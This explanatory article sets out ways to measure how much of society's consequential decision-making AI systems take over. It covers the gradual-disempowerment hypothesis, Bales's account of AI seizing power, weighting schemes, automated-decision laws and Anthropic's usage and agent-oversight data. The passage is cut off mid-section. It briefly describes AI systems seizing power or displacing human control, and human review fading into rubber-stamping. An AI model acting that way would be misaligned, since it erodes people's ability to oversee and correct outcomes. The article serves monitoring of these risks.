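# Indicators of AI's share of consequential decisions and economic activity

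## Why anyone would measure AI's share of decisions

An indicator of AI's share of decisions estimates, year by year, how many of the choices that shape people's lives AI systems make instead of people, such as who gets a loan, whose benefit claim is rejected, and what a newspaper's readers see first. Economists have long tracked how national income is divided between workers and owners, but there is no agreed equivalent for decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) found no widely accepted metric for the erosion of human decision-making. They proposed some metrics based on decisive coalitions, the sets of participants who can settle a collective choice if they agree.

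Much of the interest in such an indicator comes from the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that humanity could lose its influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no single takeover event. Measurement would then be both necessary and difficult, because the loss would have no clear date, unlike a coup or a stock-market crash. For example, a bank might let software decide on its small loans, then its larger ones, then let go of the staff who used to assess them, and every step may save money and please customers. Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), argues that millions of sensible handovers can add up until people decide nothing important.

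Someone waiting for an alarming event would therefore wait too long. A single measurement would also help little, because a share of 30% means something different if it was 28% five years ago than if it was 3%. Boudreaux would instead track trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one kind of task or many. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar case for armed forces, where control might shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before commanders have ceded it. Tracking a trend requires a baseline, and records of who decided what are hard to reconstruct afterwards, which is a reason to start measuring before anyone knows whether the worry is justified.

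### Why institutions need people

The hypothesis takes its name and its best-known statement from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve ordinary people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems depend on people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it goes unnoticed because no society has ever been without it.

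Firms pay people wages, and how people spend that money guides what firms produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of GDP at around 60% for over a century. If AI systems do the work, people will lose their wages, and most will also lose their influence over production unless they have some other income.

States depend on people too. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on them as soldiers has to consider that they might refuse an order. The closest historical parallel in the argument is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or a similar source and can neglect its citizens' wishes. A government that taxed AI profits and policed its population with automated surveillance would be in much the same position.

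The cultural version borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas compete for people to adopt them, and an ideology that ruined its community tended to vanish with it. Once AI systems can write, select and pass on material themselves, an idea can spread without depending on people's survival or well-being.

When AI replaces people, they lose influence over institutions that also need them less. For example, a strike achieves nothing against a firm that has no workers. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive media, AI may produce it more effectively than people did. Firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to rivals that don't, so caution offers little protection. The loss of influence also spreads from the economy to politics, since a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profit on lobbying. Redistributing AI profits through the state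 can backfire, because citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. At the end of this process, humanity can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative and an absolute form of this loss. In the relative form, people stay rich, and may grow richer, but have less and less influence over the economy. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford land, energy or food even though the economy is wealthy. The relative form is harder to detect because GDP and household consumption could look excellent throughout.

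Firms and states clearly need people now, but the claim that they would serve people worse without that need is an inference from cases such as the oil states. Nobody has yet observed it happening with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists what to measure but contains no measurements of the process it describes.

| System | Metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category apart from labor and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; the scale of unsupervised AI spending; the division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centric industries |
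| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that people, rather than AI, primarily create; the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI; changes in how culture passes on; tests of AI's ability to move people emotionally, persuade them or invent ideologies |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and the security forces; the power of traditional democratic mechanisms to affect outcomes |
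| Links between systems | Early warnings of feedback loops; AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation; comparisons with earlier technological transitions |

AI's share of GDP is the least familiar entry. National accounts divide most income between workers and owners, so they count whatever an AI system earns as its owner's income, just like rent on a warehouse. If labor's share falls, the cause could be AI, rising rents or monopoly profits, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. Counting AI's earnings separately would help distinguish these causes. It would not settle who controls the money, since a person who owns a thousand AI agents and directs all their spending has given up very little control.

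Other entries need work before anyone can compute them. The term "major corporate decision" needs a definition, and a statute can be unreadable even if AI had no part in writing it. More seriously, a society could score high on several of these metrics because AI serves it well. Distinguishing AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence is an open research question, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Answering it requires first separating several terms.

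### Three years in a loan office

Adoption is the extent to which people or organisations use AI for any purpose. Automation means a machine does work a person used to do. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision a person would otherwise have made. Influence is the ability to change an outcome, and disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over outcomes that matter to them, whether or not they notice it.

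A bank's loan office can adopt AI and automate a task, such as drafting letters to applicants, while its officers still decide every loan. Automation researchers have long allowed for this. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) cites a classic scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in which machines can take over four functions to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It also cites Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control.

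In the second year a model scores each applicant, so the analysis is now automatic as well. Whether the office has delegated anything depends on what the officers do with the score. They are still deciding if they regularly lend to people with low scores because of information the model lacks, but if they always reject those applicants, they have delegated the decision, even if it is still part of their job descriptions.

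In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the German credit agency SCHUFA was making automated decisions when it scored people. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court disagreed and, according to the National Law Review, treated a score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that this conclusion rested on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". An indicator can use the same test, because a bank's records show how many people with low scores got loans. But the records look the same whether loan officers study every file and happen to agree with the model or never open a file.

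In the third year, the system makes the decisions. Upstart, an American lending marketplace that works with more than 100 banks and credit unions, already routinely works this way. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reports that 91% of its loans were fully automated in the third quarter of 2025. That figure counts only loans made, so it omits applicants the system turned down. "Fully automated" also means only that no one at Upstart intervened, though the lenders may have.

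*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation more broadly, as the transfer of authority to execute a task, which would already cover the letters in the first year. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as assigning both authority and responsibility, which brings in accountability for the result. The difference matters because people distinguish between doing a task and making the decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 everyday uses. In their written answers, respondents often wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. An indicator that counted execution as delegation would record these people as having handed over control they meant to keep.

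The third year does not by itself make anyone disempowered. The bank's managers may still set the lending criteria, a refused applicant may reach a person who can reverse the refusal, and the bank may be able to bring its officers back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the same is true of civilisation as a whole. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* applies this caution to metrics, noting that people who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important. But formal control is not enough to keep people empowered. The post imagines an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. A manager who can adjust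 any setting of the lending model but can't predict what the adjustment will do is in a similar position.

People can also lose influence early, in the second year, while they still sign off on every decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams produce work that departs from the values of people working alone, but outcompete them by being more efficient, important work drifts away from human values even though a person is involved throughout. A count of fully automated decisions would not detect this change.

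### Power to and power over

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) shows that AI can gain power without people losing out, by distinguishing two senses of power. One party has "power over" another to the extent that it can get the other to do things it wouldn't otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Someone can gain "power to" without making anyone worse off, as when a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich while the patients grow healthy. Illegitimate "power over" someone, which Bales calls domination, always has a loser, but other forms can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs the players with their consent and for their good.

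Bales is concerned with AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinction also applies to slow replacement. Suppose the loan officers decide 1,000 applications a month, and the bank adds a system that decides 9,000 applications for very small loans of a kind it didn't offer before. AI's decision share, the fraction of all decisions that AI makes, rises from zero to 90%. Yet the officers still make as many decisions as before, and thousands of people can now borrow who couldn't.

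Suppose three executives use the software to take every lending decision away from the branches, and write its criteria themselves. The officers lose power, as do the applicants who could once plead their case in person, but the executives gain it, not the software. People may also lose power without anyone gaining it. Bales mentions a world in which AI is used in so many places that people can no longer understand events well enough to shape them, although no AI system has seized power. A rising decision share is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of human influence, and an indicator has to record who could still have changed the outcome.

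The hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues is disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it leaves out the resistance AI would provoke, and the forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that its convincing versions are really cases of misaligned AI or of a few people gaining power over the rest. Measuring AI's share of decisions doesn't require taking a side. If AI use rose sharply for years while override rates, appeals and labor's share of income all held steady, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Critics need the figures too, because the forum post suggests that society can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, which requires someone to notice them.

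At the loan office, researchers would first have to choose whether to count applications, loans or euros lent, and whether a score counts as a decision. Otherwise the answer will depend on what the software happens to log. They would then collect the scores, the outcomes and every case in which an officer departed from the recommendation. They would also have to test the officers' review, for instance by slipping in files with known errors and counting how many the officers catch. They could interpret AI's share only after these steps, because a 90% share means something quite different when officers catch the errors and can reverse a refusal than when they can do neither.

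## Deciding what to count and how to weight it

Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year with the help of AI. An analyst could use the same records to calculate AI's share of them as 95%, 88%, 41% or 5%, depending on the counting method. The analyst has to choose a unit (what counts as one decision), a denominator (the full set of decisions, human and machine), a weight (how much each decision counts) and a stage (which part of a decision AI must perform before the decision counts as AI's).

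### Units and denominators

To handle a claim, the office performs tasks, such as reading a payslip, and takes actions, such as sending a payment. Together these make up a case, which ends with the claimant getting some amount of money or none. A policy, such as an income limit, settles many cases in advance.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) measures how independently AI agents run a supply chain. Its unit is the task, which it describes as the smallest unit that can be observed consistently across different agent systems. Tasks suit a company monitoring its own agent, but they are a poor basis for comparing people with AI because people seldom log the steps of their work. Cases are usually better, because offices already record them and somebody gains or loses from each one. Policies need a separate count, since a single policy can matter more than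 a large number of cases.

The denominator has to include decisions that never touched the software. A supplier's log records every case its product handled but omits those an official settled over the phone. Outcomes can also be missing, as with Upstart's figure of 91%, which left out the applicants the company turned down. Decisions to do nothing are the hardest to find. If software selects which claimants to investigate, it also decides not to investigate the rest, and an office may keep no record of those decisions.

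### The benefits office in full

Give each decision a stake, *s*, and a degree of delegation, *d*, which runs from 0 if a person settles the matter to 1 if AI does. Then:

**AI's weighted share = sum of (*s* × *d*) ÷ sum of *s***

If every stake is 1, this is a plain count. The figures for the invented office are as follows.

| Decision | Number | Stake each | Total stake | Settled by AI | Stake settled by AI |
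|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 90,000 | €100 | €9 million | 100% | €9 million |
| Amendments | 9,000 | €1,000 | €9 million | 50% | €4.5 million |
| Terminations | 1,000 | €20,000 | €20 million | 10% | €2 million |
| All | 100,000 | | €38 million | | €15.5 million |

AI settles 90,000 renewals, 4,500 amendments and 100 terminations, which is 94.6% of all decisions but only 41% of the money at stake (€15.5 million out of €38 million). The two shares differ so much because the office automated the decisions with less money at stake and kept people on those with more.

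*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends letting AI make routine, low-risk decisions on its own, having it propose moderate-risk decisions under human supervision, and leaving high-risk decisions to people. In an office that followed this advice, AI's share of decisions would normally be higher by count than when weighted by stakes, so a high share by count is not alarming by itself. It would be more worrying if the stakes-weighted share started to approach the share by count, because AI would then be starting to make decisions the office had reserved for people.

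The 41% figure is right only if officials really decide the other 900 terminations. Suppose AI proposes all 900 and the officials approve every one without opening the file. This is nominal review, meaning human approval that exists on paper but doesn't change outcomes, so *d* for those cases is 1 rather than 0. AI's share by value rises to 88%, or €33.5 million out of €38 million. Its share by count rises only from 94.6% to 95.5%, so an analyst who only counted decisions would miss the change.

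In between, the stake share is (15.5 + 18*d*) ÷ 38, where *d* is the degree of delegation for those 900 files. If officials effectively leave half of them to the AI, the share is 64%. An analyst who doesn't know *d* should publish the range from 41% to 88%, because a midpoint would suggest more knowledge than the analyst has.

Little research helps with estimating *d*. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, borrows a distinction from organisational economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. He describes two factories that spend the same amount on AI. In one, supervisors decide what to do with the AI's recommendations and pass instructions down, while in the other, operators can act on the recommendations or override them. The two factories would look the same in a survey of AI spending. In Espinal Maya's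 review of 120 papers on human-centred workplaces, only 14 provided direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

Using average stakes can also distort AI's share. The table gives every termination a stake of €20,000, but an office would probably automate the simplest and smallest ones first. If the 100 automated terminations were worth €5,000 each and the total for all terminations stayed at €20 million, AI's share would be 37% rather than 41%. Recording the stake of each case avoids this problem.

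### Money, people and reversibility

Money is the easiest weight to collect, and it lets an analyst add up different kinds of decisions. It also gives rich people's affairs more weight than poor people's. Adding a single €38 million property loan, decided by a banker, to the benefits office's records halves AI's share from 40% to 20%, though nothing has changed for any claimant. Decisions about custody, parole or surgery have no obvious price, so analysts who weight by money tend to leave them out or invent a price.

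Weighting by the number of people affected avoids both problems. But in the benefits office each decision affects one claimant, so the share goes back to 94.6%. Even if each termination affected a household of four, the share would only fall to 92%. A headcount gives losing an income the same weight as renewing a €100 payment. It works better for decisions that affect many people slightly, such as a change to a bus timetable, than for those that affect a few people severely.

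Reversibility matters because people keep some influence over a decision they can undo. An analyst could weight each decision by how long it takes to correct a mistake. If a correction takes one day for a renewal, 10 for an amendment and 100 for a termination, AI's share is 52%. But an official correction doesn't always restore what someone lost, as when a claimant wins an appeal after being evicted. Reversibility also depends on whether the office keeps officials who know how to assess claims by hand. If it dismisses them, every automated decision becomes harder to reverse, including those made years ago.

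No single weight captures all of this, and a blend of the three would hide which weighted share had changed. Publishing the share under each weight, with the categories listed separately, is more informative. The weights should stay fixed from year to year, as statisticians hold a basket of goods fixed when they measure inflation. Otherwise the share can change because the analyst's opinion of what matters has changed.

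### The stage at which AI acts

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the four functions mentioned earlier, and an analyst can calculate AI's share separately for each. Suppose software in the benefits office collects the records, calculates the entitlement and makes or stops the payment in every case. Weighted by stake, AI's share would be 100% for gathering, analysis and execution, and 41% for selection. The average of the four is 85%, which doesn't describe any part of the office's work.

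Selection matters most for a decision share because it is the stage where someone settles the outcome. But the earlier stages can determine the selection. An official who reads only an AI's summary may never learn that the claimant was in hospital when the form was due. Choosing which options the decider sees is also a form of influence, called agenda control. A separate figure for analysis would at least show how many officials depend on an AI's account of the case.

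The model also starts with a decision that has already been identified, but AI agents increasingly define tasks themselves. In the scheme that Trumpler and colleagues adapt from earlier work, an agent with little autonomy carries out tasks that people define. With more autonomy, agents form the tasks, then break the goal into smaller goals, and at the highest levels interpret the goal itself. People still own the goal at every level. An analyst who looked only at the selection stage could credit a person with choosing between two suppliers and miss that an agent had decided the company needed a new one.

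### How a share can mislead

The largest errors come from confusing a rule with its applications. Suppose officials wrote the formula for renewals, and any claimant could calculate the result by hand. The software that applies the formula 90,000 times is carrying out a decision that people have already made, so *d* for renewals should be close to 0. This lowers AI's share from 94.6% to 4.6% by count, and from 41% to 17% by stake. If a trained model instead decides the same renewals in ways that no official could predict, the original figures are right.

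The reverse mistake, overlooking AI's role in setting policy, is easier to miss. Suppose an AI system chooses the income limit, a minister adopts it unread, and officials then process every claim by hand. A count of cases would show people making every decision, even though AI made the most important one by setting the limit. Adding the limit to the 100,000 cases as one more decision would give it almost no weight, while crediting AI with every case would ignore the officials' judgement about who meets the limit. Listing cases and policies separately, and noting how many cases each policy governs, avoids having to choose between the two counts.

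New decisions can also inflate AI's share, as the very small loans did in the earlier bank example. Suppose the benefits office starts checking renewals monthly instead of once a year, because the software makes checking almost free. The software now makes 1,080,000 renewal decisions a year, and AI's share by count rises to 99.5%. If the analyst gives each monthly check the old stake of €100, AI's share by stake also rises, from 41% to 84%. Dividing the €100 across the twelve checks keeps the share at 41%, which is right because the same money is at stake. It also helps to report the number of human decisions alongside the share, since readers can then see that officials still make 5,400 decisions a year, as before.

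Splitting tasks has a similar effect. Trumpler and colleagues score an agent's autonomy with two rates. The initiative rate is the fraction of tasks that the agent created itself, and the consultation rate is the fraction on which it consulted someone else. The score is a weighted average of the initiative rate and one minus the consultation rate. If an agent gets three tasks from a person, consults the person on all three, and creates three more itself, both rates are 0.5, and so is the score with equal weights. If the agent then splits its own three tasks into nine, the initiative rate rises to 0.75, the consultation rate falls to 0.25, and the score rises to 0.75, even though the person has given up no control. Drawing up a fixed list of cases before anyone sees how the software divides its work prevents this.

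The same paper illustrates that a record of consultation may mean little. Trumpler and colleagues ran 240 simulations of the beer distribution game, a classic exercise in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer try to control their stocks. AI agents ran the companies and could consult a user, which was a function that approved everything so that its answers would not affect the agents' behaviour. Each task with a consultation lowered an agent's autonomy score, even though the user could never refuse. Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor but higher costs for the retailer, so a high score does not show whether the delegation was wise.

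### What the law counts

Legislators writing laws on automated decisions have also had to define which decisions matter and how much AI must contribute. Their definitions are useful to analysts because organisations will keep records to match them, but the definitions differ widely.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Part AI must play |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The decision rests solely on automated processing |
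| EU AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Uses on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | More than a narrow or preparatory aid, unless the system profiles people, which always counts |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits | The output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor |
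| California, privacy regulations | Finance, housing, education, jobs and healthcare | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| US federal agencies, 2025 White House memorandum | Those with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety | The output is a principal basis for the decision |

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers decisions about individual people, while the EU's AI Act classifies systems. One high-risk system might make ten decisions a year or ten million, so we can learn almost nothing about AI's share of decisions by counting high-risk systems.

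Both laws have been under revision. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, described this proposal as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped the change. The wider package was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

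In the United States, the Colorado and California rules both start to apply on 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls their thresholds "vastly different" and notes that many systems fall outside California's rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses. Colorado's law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the earlier act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the test is now whether the output is a "non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending.

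The threshold for more than de minimis, or trivial, influence remains contested. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. Under the stricter one, an AI score counts unless its effect was trivial, even if other factors mattered more. Under the looser one, the score may not count if independent evidence played a much larger role, which brings back something close to the old "substantial factor" test. Under both, the department would presume that an AI output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker saw it beforehand, and the outcome agreed with it.

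The department's revised draft of October 2026 kept a presumption of this kind. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) wants the presumption narrowed. Enforcement is also uncertain. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in June 2026 that a court had stayed enforcement while the AI company xAI challenges the law.

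These tests produce very different results for the benefits office. A literal reading of "solely automated" covers the 94,600 decisions that no official touched, or 41% by stake. Colorado's presumption would add the 900 terminations that officials approved after seeing an AI proposal, raising the share to 88%. The European court's SCHUFA judgment could also bring those terminations under Article 22 if the officials drew strongly on the proposals. But the Colorado presumption would cover even approvals by officials who studied every file and happened to agree with the AI, so it measures possible influence rather than delegation. The literal reading and the Colorado presumption are therefore most useful as lower and upper bounds.

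An indicator that used Colorado's definition would have the same gaps. The law excludes advertising, search, product recommendations and content moderation, so it leaves out most of AI's influence on what people see. It excludes fraud prevention, though a fraud alert can stop a claimant's payments. It also covers only decisions about individuals, so an income limit written by AI would not count as a decision.

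The draft rules contain one idea worth copying. Under the stricter standard, a decision-maker can rebut the presumption by showing that they recorded their own judgment before the AI's output was available. If the benefits office asked its officials to record their judgments this way for even a sample of the 900 terminations, it could see how often they changed their minds after reading the proposal. It would then have some evidence for choosing a figure between 41% and 88%.

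## Reading usage data from AI companies and adoption surveys

Few offices keep the records needed for such a calculation, but AI companies have logs of what people ask their products to do. Some publish statistics from these logs, called usage indices. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has published a prominent one, the Anthropic Economic Index, since 2025. A usage index measures adoption directly, but how much it can tell us about delegation depends on how the company samples and classifies its logs.

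### From a conversation to a statistic

Suppose an official at a benefits office pastes a claimant's file into Claude and asks for a letter refusing the claim. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) turns conversations like this into statistics, using two random samples from one week in November 2025: a million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat product, and a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. To protect users' privacy, Claude, rather than people, classified the transcripts. It matched each one to a task in O*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and answered set questions, such as whether the conversation was for work, how long a person would have needed to do the task, and whether Claude had succeeded.

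The index would probably count the official's request as one work conversation about preparing correspondence. It would not show whether the official had already decided to refuse the claim or whether Claude's reading of the file settled it. It also would not show whether a supervisor later threw the letter away.

Appel and colleagues checked the chat classifications against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, which Anthropic had permission to read because the users had sent in feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic examples. Neither set represents real traffic, and the researchers are confident only in the direction of their measures, not the exact values. A large gap between two products is therefore more believable than a change of two or three percentage points between reports. Claude also judges its own work, and users have not confirmed its estimates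 that it succeeded in 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records.

The samples leave out many of the institutions that make consequential decisions. The chat sample covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans, which mostly serve individuals, and the API sample covers only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. A bank could use Claude through Amazon's cloud, or another company's model, to refuse thousands of loans without appearing in either sample.

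### The rise and fall of directive use

The index sorts conversations into five modes, two of which count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user automates a task but gives Claude feedback as needed. The other three modes count as augmentation: learning (asking for information or an explanation), task iteration (working on something together) and validation (asking Claude to comment on the user's own work). A few conversations fit none of the five modes (3% in November 2025).

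| Chat conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

A rise in directive use by August 2025 suggested that people were quickly learning to hand over whole tasks, but more than half of that rise had disappeared three months later. Anthropic (2026) reported in March 2026 that augmentation in chat had risen slightly again by February because people asked for more explanations and more comments on their own work.

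People may have become less willing to hand tasks over, but there are other possible explanations for the fall. Anthropic added features to the chat product that autumn, including file creation and memory across conversations, which may have encouraged people to work with Claude for longer. It also changed the classifying model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Appel and colleagues say that such changes usually have modest effects, but the fall was only seven points. Classifying the same sample with both models would show how much of the fall came from the new model.

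Users can also move to another product. If 10 of every 100 chat conversations, all of them directive, had moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the directive share in chat would have dropped from 39% to 32% (29 out of 90), even if people still delegated all the same tasks. This can't fully explain the shift towards augmentation in late 2025, which extended well beyond coding. But coding did keep moving out of chat, so the chat data alone understates how much work people hand over.

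API traffic has to be read separately from chat. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share in chat, and about three-quarters counted as automation. Some of this gap may come from how Anthropic samples the API. It can't link one request to the next, so it classifies each prompt and response in isolation, and part of a long exchange can look like a simple instruction.

By February 2026, automation's share of API traffic had dropped sharply, although Anthropic describes the coding work that was moving to the API as becoming more automated. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, which the index labels as distinct tasks. As Claude Code grew, fragments of coding jobs made up more of the sample. This made February's traffic hard to compare with November's, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that businesses had taken work back from AI.

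Usage shares also depend on when the data is collected. Coursework fell from 19% of chat conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and found that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Continuous sampling makes it possible to average out these swings. But the June report also combines chat with Cowork, an agent product that can work on long tasks, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier chat series.

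### Why automation is not the same as delegation

Appel and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French. The request is directive, but it leaves Claude little to decide. They therefore introduced a separate measure, autonomy. Claude rates each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) by how much decision-making the user left to it. The average chat conversation in November 2025 scored 3.4.

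The automation share and the average level of autonomy can give opposite results. API customers use Claude in a directive way twice as often as chat users do, yet chat users give it more autonomy on average. From November to February, chat users granted slightly more autonomy even though augmentation also rose slightly. An analyst who measured delegation by the automation share would have ranked the two products in the wrong order and missed the increase in autonomy.

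In June 2026 Anthropic compared how much autonomy users gave Claude across 31 kinds of output. Calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations, which involve many choices, scored highest. For 26 of the 31, users gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, and the average gap across all conversations was 0.37 points. About a third of the gap arose because people make different things with the two kinds of product, and the rest because they hand over more of the same task in Claude Code. For blog posts, the median user of chat or Cowork went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt.

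Claude Code also runs on stronger models more often, but this explains only part of the difference. Among conversations with Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. Product design seems to affect how much people delegate. Average autonomy could therefore rise because a company steered its customers towards a new product, even if they trusted AI no more than before.

It is hard to say whether 0.37 points is a lot, because a step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as a step from 4 to 5, and there is no way to convert either into a share of decisions. The scale also doesn't measure stakes. Claude has much less freedom when it rejects a benefit claim under a fixed rule than when it designs a video game, but the rejection may leave someone without income, while the game affects almost nobody's rights.

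### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the closest the company has come to measuring AI's share of decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

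The two figures are better published separately, because splitting tasks into smaller parts would distort a combined figure, just as it distorts Trumpler and colleagues' autonomy score. In a session with 5 planning and 20 execution decisions, the two averages imply that Claude makes 70% of all decisions. If the model groups the same execution work into 5 larger decisions, Claude's share falls to 55%. Neither percentage gives more weight to choosing what to build, which usually matters more than choosing which file to edit.

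Claude did more per instruction for users who knew more about the subject of their task. In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Experts were also more likely to get what they wanted. The amount of work that AI does between instructions is therefore a poor measure of lost control, since it was highest among the people best able to direct it.

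These results apply only to sessions in which a person takes part. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, where people presumably make fewer of the decisions. It describes such use as a substantial share of activity.

### A million agent actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) addresses oversight more directly. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, each a single action by an AI agent, such as running a program or sending a message. They also studied Claude Code sessions, which they could follow from start to finish.

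Claude classified the tool calls and found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible to Claude. In manual checks, Claude's findings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes identified involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript may contain a customer's message because an agent is analysing it, not because the customer is directing the agent. Anthropic also can't see human review that happens elsewhere, such as an employee approving every refund in a separate program before the money leaves, so the figure isn't an upper bound on human review of the whole process. Nor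 does it measure whether the people involved changed any outcomes.

The 0.8% figure depends heavily on whether actions or cases are counted. An agent that opens 199 documents and then emails a claimant a refusal has taken one irreversible action in 200, or 0.5%, but the share by case is 100%. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, agents that take many small steps dominate the results, and software engineering alone accounts for nearly half of the calls. The figure shows that most agent actions are easy to undo, but not that most of the matters agents settle are.

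The averages also hide rare uses. Anthropic had Claude score actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk, then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. It also excluded groups with too few customers, so an unusual but important use by one government agency would not appear.

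### More automatic approval and more interruptions

When Anthropic did the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Taken alone, this looks like oversight fading as people grow comfortable with the tool. But users with more experience also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work Claude does before it stops.)

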